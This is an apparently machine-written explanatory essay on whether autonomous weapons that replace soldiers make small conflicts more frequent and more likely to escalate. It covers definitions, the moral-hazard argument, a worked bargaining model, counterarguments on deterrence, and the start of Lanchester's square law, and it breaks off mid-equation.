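# Autonomous weapons that replace soldiers, and the risk that small conflicts escalate

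## What autonomous weapons, low-intensity conflict and escalation are

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Armed forces have had simple ones for decades. Machine learning, which trains software on examples instead of writing out its rules by hand, now lets such weapons take over combat tasks that used to put soldiers under fire. Some argue that governments will fight more readily once fewer of their own soldiers die, so that small conflicts become more common and some of them escalate out of control. Critics reply that these weapons calm crises or help defenders, or that they replace far fewer soldiers than people claim.

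### What machine learning adds to a weapon

The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, is a good example of autonomy before machine learning. It circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar's emissions, then dives into the radar and destroys both. Nobody approves the individual attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* counts the Harpy as arguably autonomous in the American military's sense, and that seems right, although the drone recognises only one kind of radio signal. It cannot find a tank, a truck or a soldier because they don't emit that signal.

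Machine learning lets a weapon with a camera find objects that give off no signal. Engineers train a neural network on labelled images until it can recognise a tank in a picture it has never processed before. Running the same software on successive video frames lets the weapon follow a moving target. When jamming has cut both a drone's satellite navigation and the radio link to its operator, the drone can still navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images.

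Much of this goes into what manufacturers call "last mile" autonomy, which *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) divides into two uses. In the first, the weapon makes the final choice of target within tight limits that people have set beforehand. In the second, a person flies the drone, and the software finishes the attack only if jamming breaks the link. Ukrainian firms sell modules for the second use to counter Russian jamming. Aircraft with greater autonomy would receive a broad goal and plan their own attack, mostly as "wingmen" to a human pilot. The German firm Helsing has already let its Centaur software fly a Gripen fighter in mock combat against a human pilot, with another person aboard the Gripen to supervise.

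Learned recognition is limited by the images used to train it. Hanwha Aerospace, a South Korean manufacturer, advertises an anti-tank missile whose algorithm learned from more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues point out that this equals about nine and a quarter hours of film at cinema speed, and they doubt it is enough for a weapon that kills the people inside its targets. The comparison is a little unfair, as the paper partly concedes, because engineers can pick still images that differ far more than neighbouring film frames do. But the concern still holds, because a network does well on scenes that resemble its training images, and its makers cannot fully predict what it will do with other scenes.

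### Remotely operated weapons, autonomous weapons and the "loop"

An uncrewed system is any vehicle or aircraft with nobody aboard. An armed one is remotely operated if a person at a distance chooses each target and fires, as with the American Reaper drone, and autonomous if the machine chooses the targets itself.

Remotely operated and autonomous weapons both keep soldiers out of the line of fire. If governments fight more readily when their own people are safe, that should already be visible with remotely operated drones, which account for most of the available history. Autonomy also lets one person send out many machines at once, because none of them needs a pilot, and it lets a machine fire before any human has had time to think about whether it should.

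Writers often fail to distinguish remotely controlled drones from autonomous weapons. An essay in The Forge, a publication of the Australian defence department, classes such drones as "automated" systems and makes the same argument about them and autonomous weapons. It claims that leaders take bigger risks with machines and bases this on three drone incidents, none of which involved a weapon that chose its own target.

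Specialists usually describe the human role by its place in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen. Examples are remotely operated weapons and a homing missile that a soldier has locked onto a particular tank. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry against incoming missiles, can work this way, and its supervisor has a few seconds to stop it. With the human *out of* the loop, as with a Harpy in flight, either nobody is watching or anyone watching is unable to intervene.

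Whether a human is in the loop or on the loop depends on a military's procedures as well as the weapon's design. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023, according to Just Security, that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which would put the human in the loop. A military could presumably drop that requirement by changing its procedures. An adversary who sees such a drone approach cannot tell which procedure is in force.

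### The American definition, and the lack of an agreed one

The most quoted definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The definition explicitly includes weapons that a supervisor can override, so it covers both human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop systems. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive dropped "human" from the 2012 version's phrase "human operator", but the change matters little because the Pentagon defines an operator as a person.

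The Pentagon's next level down is the semi-autonomous weapon, which may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. This distinction can be hard to apply. The Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area and attack the tanks one at a time, the Pentagon's wording does not make clear whether a person or the swarm selected those targets.

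The wording may soon change. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

There is no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms with excessively cruel or indiscriminate effects. In September 2026 the convention's expert group included in its report a working description fairly close to the American one. In November the member states gave the group two years to draw up an instrument but did not decide whether it will be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

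Definitions vary even more outside government. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes weapons that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input". The essay in The Forge follows the scholar Heather Roff and reserves the word "autonomous" for machines that carry artificial intelligence and can learn and adapt. The Harpy is autonomous in Human Rights Watch's sense and very likely in the Pentagon's, but not in Roff's. A landmine would arguably meet the Pentagon's wording too, but the directive excludes mines. People who agree on all the facts can therefore still disagree about whether autonomous weapons are more than thirty years old or barely exist.

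### Low-intensity conflict

Low-intensity conflict is armed confrontation short of full-scale war, such as raids, border clashes, the shooting down of aircraft, and fighting through proxies. The term has no precise boundaries in ordinary use, but researchers who count conflicts need them and mostly set them by the number of deaths.

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden, one of the standard sources, records a state-based armed conflict when fighting over territory or government, with a state on at least one side, causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. It classifies the conflict as a war if deaths reach 1,000 in a year. The range from 25 to 999 is the closest thing to a numerical definition of low-intensity conflict. The Correlates of War project, an older American effort, also sets the threshold for war at 1,000 battle deaths. It keeps a separate list of "militarized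 interstate disputes", in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another short of war. That list has no minimum number of deaths, so a single shootdown can qualify, but it covers only clashes between states and not a government's fight with insurgents.

These thresholds matter more than usual when machines do the fighting. Suppose two neighbouring states destroy forty of each other's drones in a year and kill nobody. That would not be an armed conflict under the Uppsala criteria, but it would be at least one militarized dispute, perhaps several, under the Correlates of War criteria. If machines do replace soldiers, deaths per clash should fall, and a measure of conflict based on deaths could fall even as the number of clashes rises.

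### Escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity of a conflict or in its geographic reach. Herman Kahn, an American Cold War strategist, described it as a ladder. In the 1962 version that The Forge reproduces, the bottom rung is "subcrisis disagreement", shows of force and limited military confrontations are higher up, and all-out war is near the top. Richard Smoke, a later theorist, judged escalation less by the size of an act than by whether it crossed a limit that both sides had recognised. By his test, firing one shell at a city that both armies had spared is escalation, but firing a thousand more at a front already under bombardment may not be.

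*Vertical* escalation is a rise in the intensity of a conflict. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then bombed the base that had launched it. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid, and Israel responded by striking Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus.

*Horizontal* escalation is the spread of a conflict to a wider area, as when American ground troops crossed from South Vietnam into Cambodia in 1970 to attack communist bases. Some writers extend the term to cover a move into a new kind of warfare. The Forge applies it to the cyber-attacks that the United States launched on Iranian radar and missile batteries in 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone.

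Escalation can also be inadvertent or accidental. It is *inadvertent* when someone acts deliberately but fails to foresee how the act will affect the opponent. In the autumn of 1950, American commanders in Korea pushed north towards the Chinese border, believing China would stay out, and China sent in a large army. Escalation is *accidental* when it follows from an act that nobody ordered, such as a malfunction or an attack on a misidentified target. In August 1940, German bombers got lost and bombed central London against Hitler's instructions. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and within two weeks Germany had begun bombing London heavily.

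An accident does not always escalate. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The Forge cites the case as evidence that errors with automated systems lead to escalation, and Iran's leaders did treat the shootdown as deliberate and call their people to the front. But Iran accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq later that month. The Vincennes also had humans in the loop, who gave the order to fire.

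Accidental and inadvertent escalation are easy to confuse when the weapons are autonomous. Suppose an admiral sends armed machines to patrol a strait, and one of them sinks a coastguard boat that its software mistook for an attack craft. Any escalation that follows is accidental, because the admiral ordered the patrol but not that shot. If the admiral instead orders the machines to destroy a foreign drone, and the drone's owner unexpectedly treats the loss as an act of war, the escalation is inadvertent. Better software might prevent the sinking, but it would not correct the admiral's misjudgement of how the drone's owner would react.

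Either route can lead to what Smoke described as uncontrolled escalation. One side crosses a limit without grasping the full consequences, the other side crosses another in response, and the conflict keeps escalating although neither government intended it to.

### The claim in four links

The claim that autonomous weapons endanger peace by replacing soldiers is a chain:

1. Machines replace soldiers. The technical word is substitution: a machine does a combat task in place of a soldier who would otherwise have been exposed to fire.
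2. Force becomes politically cheaper. The political cost of war is the support a government loses at home by fighting, above all through its own casualties. Leaders who no longer bear that cost may take larger risks, a problem that economists call moral hazard.
3. Small conflicts multiply, because governments enter fights that they would once have avoided.
4. Some of those conflicts escalate beyond control, at worst into war between peer adversaries, meaning states of roughly equal military strength.

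Each link can fail separately. Drones may mostly do jobs for which no army would have risked a soldier, in which case they replace few soldiers. Even if they do replace soldiers, voters may turn against a war for other reasons, such as its expense or the civilians it kills. Force may become easier to use for attackers and defenders alike, leaving the number of conflicts about the same. Or small conflicts may double in number while the share that escalates falls by half, leaving as many large wars as before. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg has evidence for something like this last case. In his wargames and surveys, participants retaliated less for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft, a pattern called remote-controlled restraint.

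The fourth link can also hold when the first three do not. A machine that fires on the wrong ship during an existing standoff could cause escalation even if no government had become more willing to fight.

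## The case that replacing soldiers makes war more likely

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) defend all four links of that chain in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, a position paper from ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The four authors work in neuroscience and machine learning. They argue from other people's research and present no new experiments or data.

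### Why better weapons would make the problem worse

Most objections to autonomous weapons concern mistakes, such as bombing a school bus or shooting a soldier who is trying to surrender. Simmons-Edler and colleagues take these objections seriously, and ideally they would ban weapons that kill without direct human involvement. But for the sake of argument they assume that no ban comes, that the weapons comply with basic military ethics, and that they kill no more civilians than conventional forces would. They admit that this is optimistic, but it means nobody can answer their argument by promising more accurate software.

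Armed forces are developing autonomous weapons largely to take soldiers out of direct combat. The argument is that this makes it politically easier for governments to start and escalate conflicts, so they will do both more often. Each war may well kill fewer people, but if machines halve the deaths per war and the number of wars triples, total deaths rise by half.

The effect grows as the weapons improve. A ground robot that gets stuck in ditches and shoots at tractors by mistake needs infantry behind it, who can be killed, but a robot that can hold a town on its own needs no infantry. Engineers who fix the robot's faults therefore also help to take soldiers off the battlefield, and this removes the restraint that the risk of casualties places on the government. This argument seems right, provided that casualties do restrain governments.

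Simmons-Edler and colleagues think the risk arises whether the machines are highly autonomous or under strict human control, as long as they are critical to warfare and replace people on the battlefield. They therefore want armies to keep soldiers fighting alongside the machines, not just to keep a human operator in control of them.

Replacing soldiers with machines could also reduce the political risk of going to war, because voters can only punish a government for what they know about. With fewer people at the front, journalists and civilian overseers would learn less about what happens there, and governments would find it easier to hide war crimes. Leaders themselves might overestimate weapons that few outsiders have assessed.

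This argument is a forecast, mostly about the armies of the 2030s. In 2024 Simmons-Edler and colleagues judged that no country's defence yet depended on autonomous weapons, but they thought this might change within five to ten years.

### Strong states against weak ones

The argument works differently depending on whether the two sides are equally strong. When a strong state attacks a much weaker one, its leaders have little fear of losing, so opposition at home is one of the few things that hold them back. That opposition grows with their own side's casualties. An invasion by machines would kill fewer of the attacker's soldiers and so meet less opposition at home.

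This argument extends an older one about drones from raids to invasions. The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps made the older argument in *The Moral Hazard of Drones*, a July 2012 essay for the New York Times philosophy forum The Stone. They begin with Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to murder the king and take his throne. The ring makes the murder easy and safe, but that does not justify it. Kaag and Kreps think drones similarly encourage people to confuse what a government can do easily with what it ought to do. Their example concerns the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law that limits how long an American president can fight without Congress. When asked why continued air strikes did not violate the law, the Obama administration replied that they involved no American ground troops, no American casualties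 and no serious threat of any.

Kaag and Kreps call drone warfare a moral hazard because the harm falls mostly on the people living under the drones rather than on American troops. These people die at a steady rate, but in numbers low enough for the international media to overlook. Since few American troops die, there is little reaction at home, and the wars can go on indefinitely. Moral hazard should therefore make wars longer as well as more frequent, and counting only new conflicts would miss the effect on their length.

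Other critics of the drone campaign worried that drones would weaken the principle that war should be a last resort. The political scientist Daniel Brunstetter, quoted in UC Irvine's *The moral case for drones* (2012), feared that drones were becoming "a default strategy to be used almost anywhere". David Cortright, a peace researcher, went further, calling any development that makes war appear easier or cheaper "deeply troubling". Taken literally, that objection would also apply to body armour and field hospitals. Benjamin Wittes and Ritika Singh, in Brookings' *Drones are a challenge and an opportunity*, replied that Cortright's real complaint was that drones make military force effective. Cortright answered in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012) that he objected to weakening the moral and political constraints on using force, not to keeping troops safer.

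Danger to troops is one of the constraints on going to war, so removing the danger weakens that constraint, whatever the intention. The moral-hazard argument therefore depends on a further premise, which its defenders seldom state, that governments should not enter many of the fights that fear of casualties now prevents. This premise is plausible for wars of aggression, but fear of casualties can also keep a government from intervening to stop a massacre, and the premise is less plausible there.

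A weak army usually hurts a stronger one by killing its soldiers, which it cannot do when machines have replaced them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect weaker states to turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians instead, both to deter the stronger side and to retaliate. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* describes a similar cycle in American counterterrorism. Militant groups that cannot reach American soldiers attack American tourists, embassy staff, exchange students and journalists. These attacks give the president a reason to send more machines, and the conflict never ends. Civilians who never agreed to the risk are killed in place of soldiers who accepted it when they enlisted.

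This prediction is hard to reconcile with the claim that machines make it politically easier to use force. Voters have a reason to oppose sending robots abroad if they expect bombings at home in return. Both claims can hold only if voters don't connect the bombings with the robots, or if the bombings make them want more force. Both reactions have followed terrorist attacks, but neither is certain.

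Simmons-Edler and colleagues also cite the past century, when dominance through new military technology sometimes led to more small conflicts and terrorism instead of stability. This history only weakly supports their claim about casualties. A dominant power has interests in more places and fewer rivals able to stop it, so it might fight more small wars even if its voters did not care about casualties.

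### What autonomy adds to remote control

Remotely operated drones already keep their pilots out of danger, but Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, point to two limits on remote control. It needs human operators, and an enemy can jam the link between operator and machine. An air force flying a thousand drones at once, each with its own pilot, would need a thousand trained pilots on every shift and a thousand working links. Drones that chose their own targets would need neither, and the main limits would be money and factory space. Kratos, an American manufacturer, has claimed that it could build several hundred of its Valkyrie uncrewed jets a year for $2 million to $5 million each.

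The number of machines determines how large a war a government can fight without casualties among its own soldiers. Remotely controlled machines have been enough for raids and targeted killings, but no government has been able to use them to invade and occupy a country without sending soldiers. If autonomous weapons made that possible, the moral hazard that Kaag and Kreps saw in counterterrorism would extend to conquest.

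Autonomy could also end the need for people at nearby bases to support drones. Remotely piloted aircraft still need ground crews for take-off and landing, usually much closer to the fighting than the United States is, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute essay. The War Powers Resolution requires a president to notify Congress within 48 hours of deploying forces, and to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorises them to stay. The law might not apply if a president could send machines with no crews at all. That reading is speculative, and Congress could amend the law to cover machines.

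Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, describe another restraint on war. Soldiers can refuse an unethical order, feel sympathy for civilians or get tired. Remote drone operators can too, but autonomous weapons cannot. This restraint acts more during a war than before one, so losing it would affect escalation more than the decision to fight.

Hendrycks and colleagues also base their argument on casualties and public support. They state in a heading that lethal autonomous weapons increase the likelihood of war, but conclude in the paragraph beneath it only that they could. Grey and Segerie go further, writing that "studies suggest" countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can rely on autonomous systems instead of troops. They cite Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who report no such study. The argument may still be correct, but repeating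 it has made it sound better tested than it is.

### Rivals of equal strength

Opposition at home can restrain a government from attacking a peer adversary, but so can fear of the adversary's armed forces and sometimes its nuclear weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore make a more limited claim about peer adversaries, which is that machines make low-intensity clashes between them more likely and that some of those clashes may widen. They say less about how this would happen than about strong states attacking weak ones.

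Jennifer Kavanagh, an analyst at the think tank Defense Priorities, says that "the human cost of war sometimes keeps us out of war." Defense Priorities' *Rise of the AI Soldiers* (2026), an extract from TIME magazine, describes a scenario in which China blockades Taiwan and the United States considers breaking the blockade. If the United States sent a crewed warship and China sank it, sailors would die, so both governments have strong reasons to hold back. An uncrewed submersible feels less confrontational for the Americans to send and for the Chinese to sink. So the Americans send it, the Chinese sink it, and two nuclear powers have used force in a crisis where the risk to crews might have stopped them. Washington must then either accept the loss or respond to it.

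An obvious objection is that if sinking a submersible is a small matter, the Americans can let it go, and the crisis may end up safer than it would have been with a crewed ship. The scenario is dangerous mainly when the two governments disagree about how serious the incident is. Removing the crew reduces what the United States risks by breaking the blockade, but the act challenges China's claim over Taiwan just as much. An American president might see the submersible as a low-risk probe while Beijing sees an attack on its sovereignty. The argument that replacing soldiers makes war between peer adversaries more likely is therefore most convincing when the act itself gives offence, whether or not anyone dies.

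An arms race might add to the danger. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that smaller conflicts are likely to spread military AI and intensify competition over it, and that arms races have been most dangerous within existing rivalries such as the one between the United States and China. But it says that whether this makes great-power war more likely is "genuinely open", and that the increase is "possibly modest".

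*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme case. In this scenario, governments promote drone-on-drone warfare because it saves lives and money. They station millions of drones along hostile borders and hand control to AI systems, since human operators could not coordinate so many. The systems follow fixed rules about when to escalate. Automated conflicts multiply and eventually merge into a global war that kills almost everyone. The scenario illustrates what could happen, with no estimate of how likely it is. It also depends on governments leaving their machines fighting long after this has stopped saving their own people.

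Simmons-Edler and colleagues concede that countries might need fully autonomous weapons as a deterrent if an aggressive power refused all limits and built autonomous forces that no conventional army, human-controlled machines or nuclear deterrent could counter. They consider this far from certain. But the concession weakens their general claim, because in that situation the threatened country's weapons would help to keep the peace, and so replacing soldiers would not always make war more likely.

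### Does cheaper war mean more war?

Two states that can foresee the losses from a war could agree on a settlement and avoid them. Reducing those losses therefore may not make war more likely in the way that cutting a product's price leads people to buy more of it. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), illustrates this with two players who must divide $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each player, an average win of $50 minus the $20 cost, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

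Now suppose that machines reduce the cost of war to $5 each. War is then worth $45 to each player, and each still prefers any split that gives them more than that. Fewer settlements are acceptable to both than before, but some remain, so two well-informed, rational players would still not fight.

Fearon concluded that explaining why rational states go to war requires identifying what stops them from reaching such a settlement or keeping to it. One obstacle is that each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reasons to bluff about them. Another is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain once it would gain from breaking it. If replacing soldiers causes more war between rational states, it must do so by making one of these obstacles worse.

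### An illustration with private costs

The following model combines lower losses from war with the first obstacle, private information. It is an illustration in the style of Fearon, with invented numbers, and it shows the direction of an effect but does not estimate any real risk.

State A wants territory from state B and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. The territory is worth 1. If B refuses, they fight. A wins with probability *p*, and the winner takes all the territory. War inflicts losses of *a* on A and *b* on B, both measured as fractions of the territory's value. A loss of 0.20 is one fifth of that value, so the same number of dead soldiers is a larger loss in a quarrel over a reef than in one over a province. B knows *b*. A knows only that *b* is equally likely to be any value between 0 and some maximum *C*.

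Before costs, A expects a share *p* from fighting. It demands *p* + *d*, where *d* is the extra it asks for because B would like to avoid a war. B keeps 1 − *p* − *d* if it gives in and expects 1 − *p* − *b* if it fights, where *b* is its cost of fighting. So B fights whenever *b* is less than *d*, which has probability *d*/*C*.

A receives *p* + *d* if B gives in and can expect *p* − *a* if B fights. A's expected payoff is therefore

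(1 − *d*/*C*)(*p* + *d*) + (*d*/*C*)(*p* − *a*) = *p* + *d* − *d*(*d* + *a*)/*C*.

A larger demand brings A more if B gives in, but it also makes B more likely to fight. The payoff is highest where its slope, 1 − (2*d* + *a*)/*C*, is zero, which gives *d* = (*C* − *a*)/2. Dividing that by *C* gives the chance of war:

**P(war) = (1 − *a*/*C*)/2, for *a* below *C*.**

If *a* is at least *C*, A asks for nothing extra and there is no war. The table gives four cases in which the two states are equally strong (*p* = 1/2).

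| Whose war becomes cheaper | A's cost, *a* | B's maximum cost, *C* | Share A demands | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0.20 | 0.40 | 60% | 25% |
| A's alone | 0.05 | 0.40 | 67.5% | about 44% |
| Both, fourfold | 0.05 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 25% |
| B's alone | 0.20 | 0.25 | 52.5% | 10% |

When only A, the challenger, automates, a refusal hurts it less, so it demands more and B refuses more often. When only B automates, A knows that B is readier to fight and demands less. When both sides' costs of war fall in the same proportion, the two effects cancel out and the chance of war does not change. In this model, then, who automates matters more than how much. A fourfold fall in A's cost alone makes war much more likely, while a fourfold fall in B's alone, to a maximum of 0.10, makes the chance of war zero.

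The same numbers illustrate moral hazard. A's expected loss from fighting, which is the chance of war multiplied by its cost to A, falls from 0.050 to about 0.022 when A alone automates. B's expected loss roughly triples, from about 0.013 to 0.038, because there are more wars and some of them now cost B more. The two losses add up to almost the same total as before, but B now bears most of it. B also gives up more territory when it does not fight.

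These results support the argument about strong states attacking weak ones. As in the table's second row, the strong state can afford to automate and makes the demands, and its opponent cannot keep up. The results give less support to the argument about peer adversaries. Simmons-Edler and colleagues themselves expect autonomous weapons to spread widely, partly because the weapons do not need advanced chips. Shield AI, an American drone maker, lists an onboard computer for its V-Bat drone with one forty-eighth of the performance threshold for American export controls in 2023. If the weapons do spread that easily, the dangerous period between two otherwise equal rivals would be while the more demanding one was ahead in automation.

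### What the model leaves out

The model's most important simplification is that lowering *C* both reduces B's cost of war and narrows the range within which A has to guess that cost. Real machines might reduce the cost without narrowing the range. Suppose that A's cost is 0.20 and B's lies between 0.10 and 0.50. The same derivation then gives a 12.5% chance of war. If machines take 0.10 off B's cost, whatever that cost was, A is as uncertain as before and the chance of war doubles to 25%. Automation by the defender makes war more likely in this example because A does not lower its demand enough to offset B's greater willingness to fight.

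If both sides' costs fall but the uncertainty stays the same, war becomes more likely. With A's cost at 0.05 and B's between 0 and 0.40, the chance of war rises from 12.5% to about 44%. The reassuring result for two rivals that automate together therefore holds only if automation reduces uncertainty in the same proportion as it reduces costs.

*Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In the model, a government and a rebel group divide resources, and then a random shock changes how well armed each one is. The right division can keep the peace if the possible shocks are small enough. As war becomes less destructive, the two sides have more to gain from fighting, so the shocks must be even smaller for peace to hold.

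There are reasons to expect autonomous weapons to increase uncertainty, at least at first. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nobody has fought a fully automated war, so governments would find it hard to judge their chances in one. They might also misjudge how far a new weapon had shifted the balance of power. In the model, both states know *p*, and its value doesn't affect the chance of war because A adjusts its demand accordingly. But if the states disagree about *p*, the disagreement can lead to war. In Fearon's $100 example, if both players are sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them both. Secret software seems likely to cause such disagreements, since a government cannot show a rival how good its software is without helping the rival defeat it.

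The model also leaves out future changes in power, which create a commitment problem. A state that expects its rival's machines to overtake its own may prefer to fight now, because it cannot trust the rival to keep today's bargain after growing stronger. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) formally models a rising and a declining power, and finds that a preventive attack is more likely when the declining power's cost of war is lower. Machines could both threaten to shift the balance of power and lower the cost of attacking before it shifts. This risk would exist even between two states that were both automating, if one was doing it faster.

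Finally, in the model, war is a single event with fixed losses. A makes one demand, and B can only yield or fight to the finish. This fits an invasion better than an incident such as the loss of a submersible off Taiwan, where each government can respond a little more strongly than the last time and neither knows where the other will stop. The model also leaves out accidents, leaders who misread their own voters, and wars with losses so low that nobody has a pressing reason to end them.

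## The case that machines restrain war or change little

Some critics of this argument expect machines to calm crises, others expect them to strengthen defenders, and still others doubt that wars between machines will kill few people. The political scientist Erik Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, agrees that cheap machines will bring more fighting but doubts that it can stay bloodless.

### Losing a machine gives less cause for revenge

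A government that loses an aircrew may have bodies to bring home, prisoners to recover and voters who want somebody punished. If it loses a drone, it mainly has to pay for another one. Gartzke uses the term "bounded loss" for the destruction of a machine that replaces a soldier. The governments on both sides can estimate the machine's value, but neither can be sure how a public will react to a dead crew. The loss of a machine is therefore smaller and easier to predict, and rivals settle more easily when they can predict their losses.

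This reply challenges only the fourth link of the claim, the step from small conflicts to large ones. It depends on the second link, because a government that faces little political backlash at home for losing a machine can both send it more readily and choose not to retaliate when it is lost. Erik Lin-Greenberg's experiments test whether people behave this way.

A machine also gives the other side something to shoot at without killing anyone. A state that objects to surveillance flights along its coast can protest, which is easy to ignore, or it can shoot down a crewed aircraft, which may start a war. Destroying a drone falls between the two. But states will probably shoot at drones more often than at crewed aircraft.

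This argument applies only to revenge for the machine itself, not for other losses that come with it. If an enemy sinks a drone boat guarding a disputed reef, the owner may also lose the reef and may fight for it.

### Machines that help defenders and deter attackers

Cheap machines can help a defender who is short of soldiers, as Ukraine has been, because a factory can turn out drones faster than a country can raise and train recruits. Even if force becomes cheaper, then, the third link in the argument, that small conflicts multiply, may not follow. If defenders get most of the saving, attackers should expect harder fights and start fewer. The bargaining model in the previous section gave that result when only the defender automated.

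Attackers can buy the same machines, though, and Gartzke describes one way they might gain more from them than defenders do. Controlling a conquered population takes many soldiers, and he thinks this expense helped end European colonialism and has discouraged conquest since. Ground robots that could patrol streets cheaply would remove much of that expense. A defender who lost the opening battles could then no longer count on wearing the occupier down.

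Machines might also prevent wars by exposing preparations for them. *Deterrence by Detection* (2020), a report by Thomas Mahnken, Travis Sharp and Grace Kim for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American defence think tank, proposes that surveillance drones watch the western Pacific and eastern Europe continuously. It argues that a state is less likely to try an opportunistic land grab if it knows that others are watching and can publish what they see. Such grabs depend on surprise. If a drone films troops boarding landing craft, the defender has time to reinforce, and the attacker can no longer pass the operation off as an exercise.

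These are mostly unarmed aircraft that replace lookouts rather than riflemen. A government could buy them and still refuse to buy autonomous weapons, so the benefits of the aircraft are a weak argument for the weapons.

Attackers can also use AI to hide, so detection deters them only while defenders are better at finding forces than attackers are at hiding them. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026) lists hiding against finding as one of the four competitions. ScienceBlog's summary of that report, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, describes what the researchers call "fog of war machines", software that would direct swarms of decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite was overhead. The defender's software would have to combine the reports of many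 sensors into one picture, and no amount of computing power guarantees that it could do so in time. A defender who has already had ten false alarms might ignore the eleventh, or might mobilise against it and alarm a neighbour who was planning nothing.

The third argument for deterrence concerns threats. Theorists have usually held that a threat is believable when making it requires a sacrifice. Sending 20,000 troops to a border is expensive and endangers them, so a bluffing government would hesitate to do it. By that standard, sending drones is a poor threat, because a government can do it without caring much about the dispute.

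Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, argued the reverse in *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2020). In her view, the target cares whether the punishment will continue, and cheap punishment can continue for a long time. Suppose a government will spend at most $12 billion on a dispute. If a campaign with crewed aircraft costs it $1 billion a month, an opponent who can hold out for eighteen months has good reason to resist, because the campaign must stop after twelve. If drones cut the cost to $100 million a month, the campaign could last ten years, and the opponent could not outlast it. Zegart also surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that they put less faith in costly signals than the theory assumes.

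The reasoning seems sound, but it applies equally to an aggressor. A state that can bombard its neighbour for ten years at little expense can also threaten to do so unless the neighbour hands over a province. Whether believable threats keep the peace depends on who makes them and what they demand. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* fairly notes that writing on military AI dwells more on risks and ethics than on bargaining advantages, but any such advantage for one state is a disadvantage for another.

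### Wars between machines may not be cheap

Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, are sceptical that AI will cause a major war. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), their article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, lists lower costs of aggression among the six. They judge all six unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight reduce the danger further. This argument addresses whether small conflicts grow into major wars. It could hold even if raids, shootdowns and border clashes became much more common, as long as leaders kept managing them.

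There is also a case against the second link, that force becomes politically easier to use. Robot forces are expensive, and they can prolong a war because a country short of willing soldiers can keep fighting as long as its factories can build robots. In the 1990s, American planners expected sensors, precision weapons and computer networks to bring a "revolution in military affairs" that would provide more military power for less money. According to Military Strategy Magazine, it did not produce a smaller or less expensive military.

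The first link, that machines replace soldiers, may also fail. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) recalls General Matthew Ridgway's warning in the 1950s against relying on air and naval power to achieve military objectives. Doing things the "cheap and easy way" can leave a void on the ground that only large numbers of foot soldiers can fill. On this view, a government that starts a war with machines may end up sending infantry anyway, which would postpone casualties rather than avoid them. Such wars would cause more casualties than leaders expected but would not necessarily be rarer, since leaders would learn this only after the war had begun.

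### Lanchester's square law

How much a machine war costs depends partly on how many machines it takes to win. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out a simple model of this during the First World War. Suppose one side has *x* aircraft and the other has *y*, and every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft. Each side then loses aircraft at a rate equal to the number of enemy aircraft multiplied by their quality, meaning how fast each one makes kills:

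d*x*/d*t* = −*q*ᵧ*y* and d*y*/d*t* = −*q*ₓ*x*

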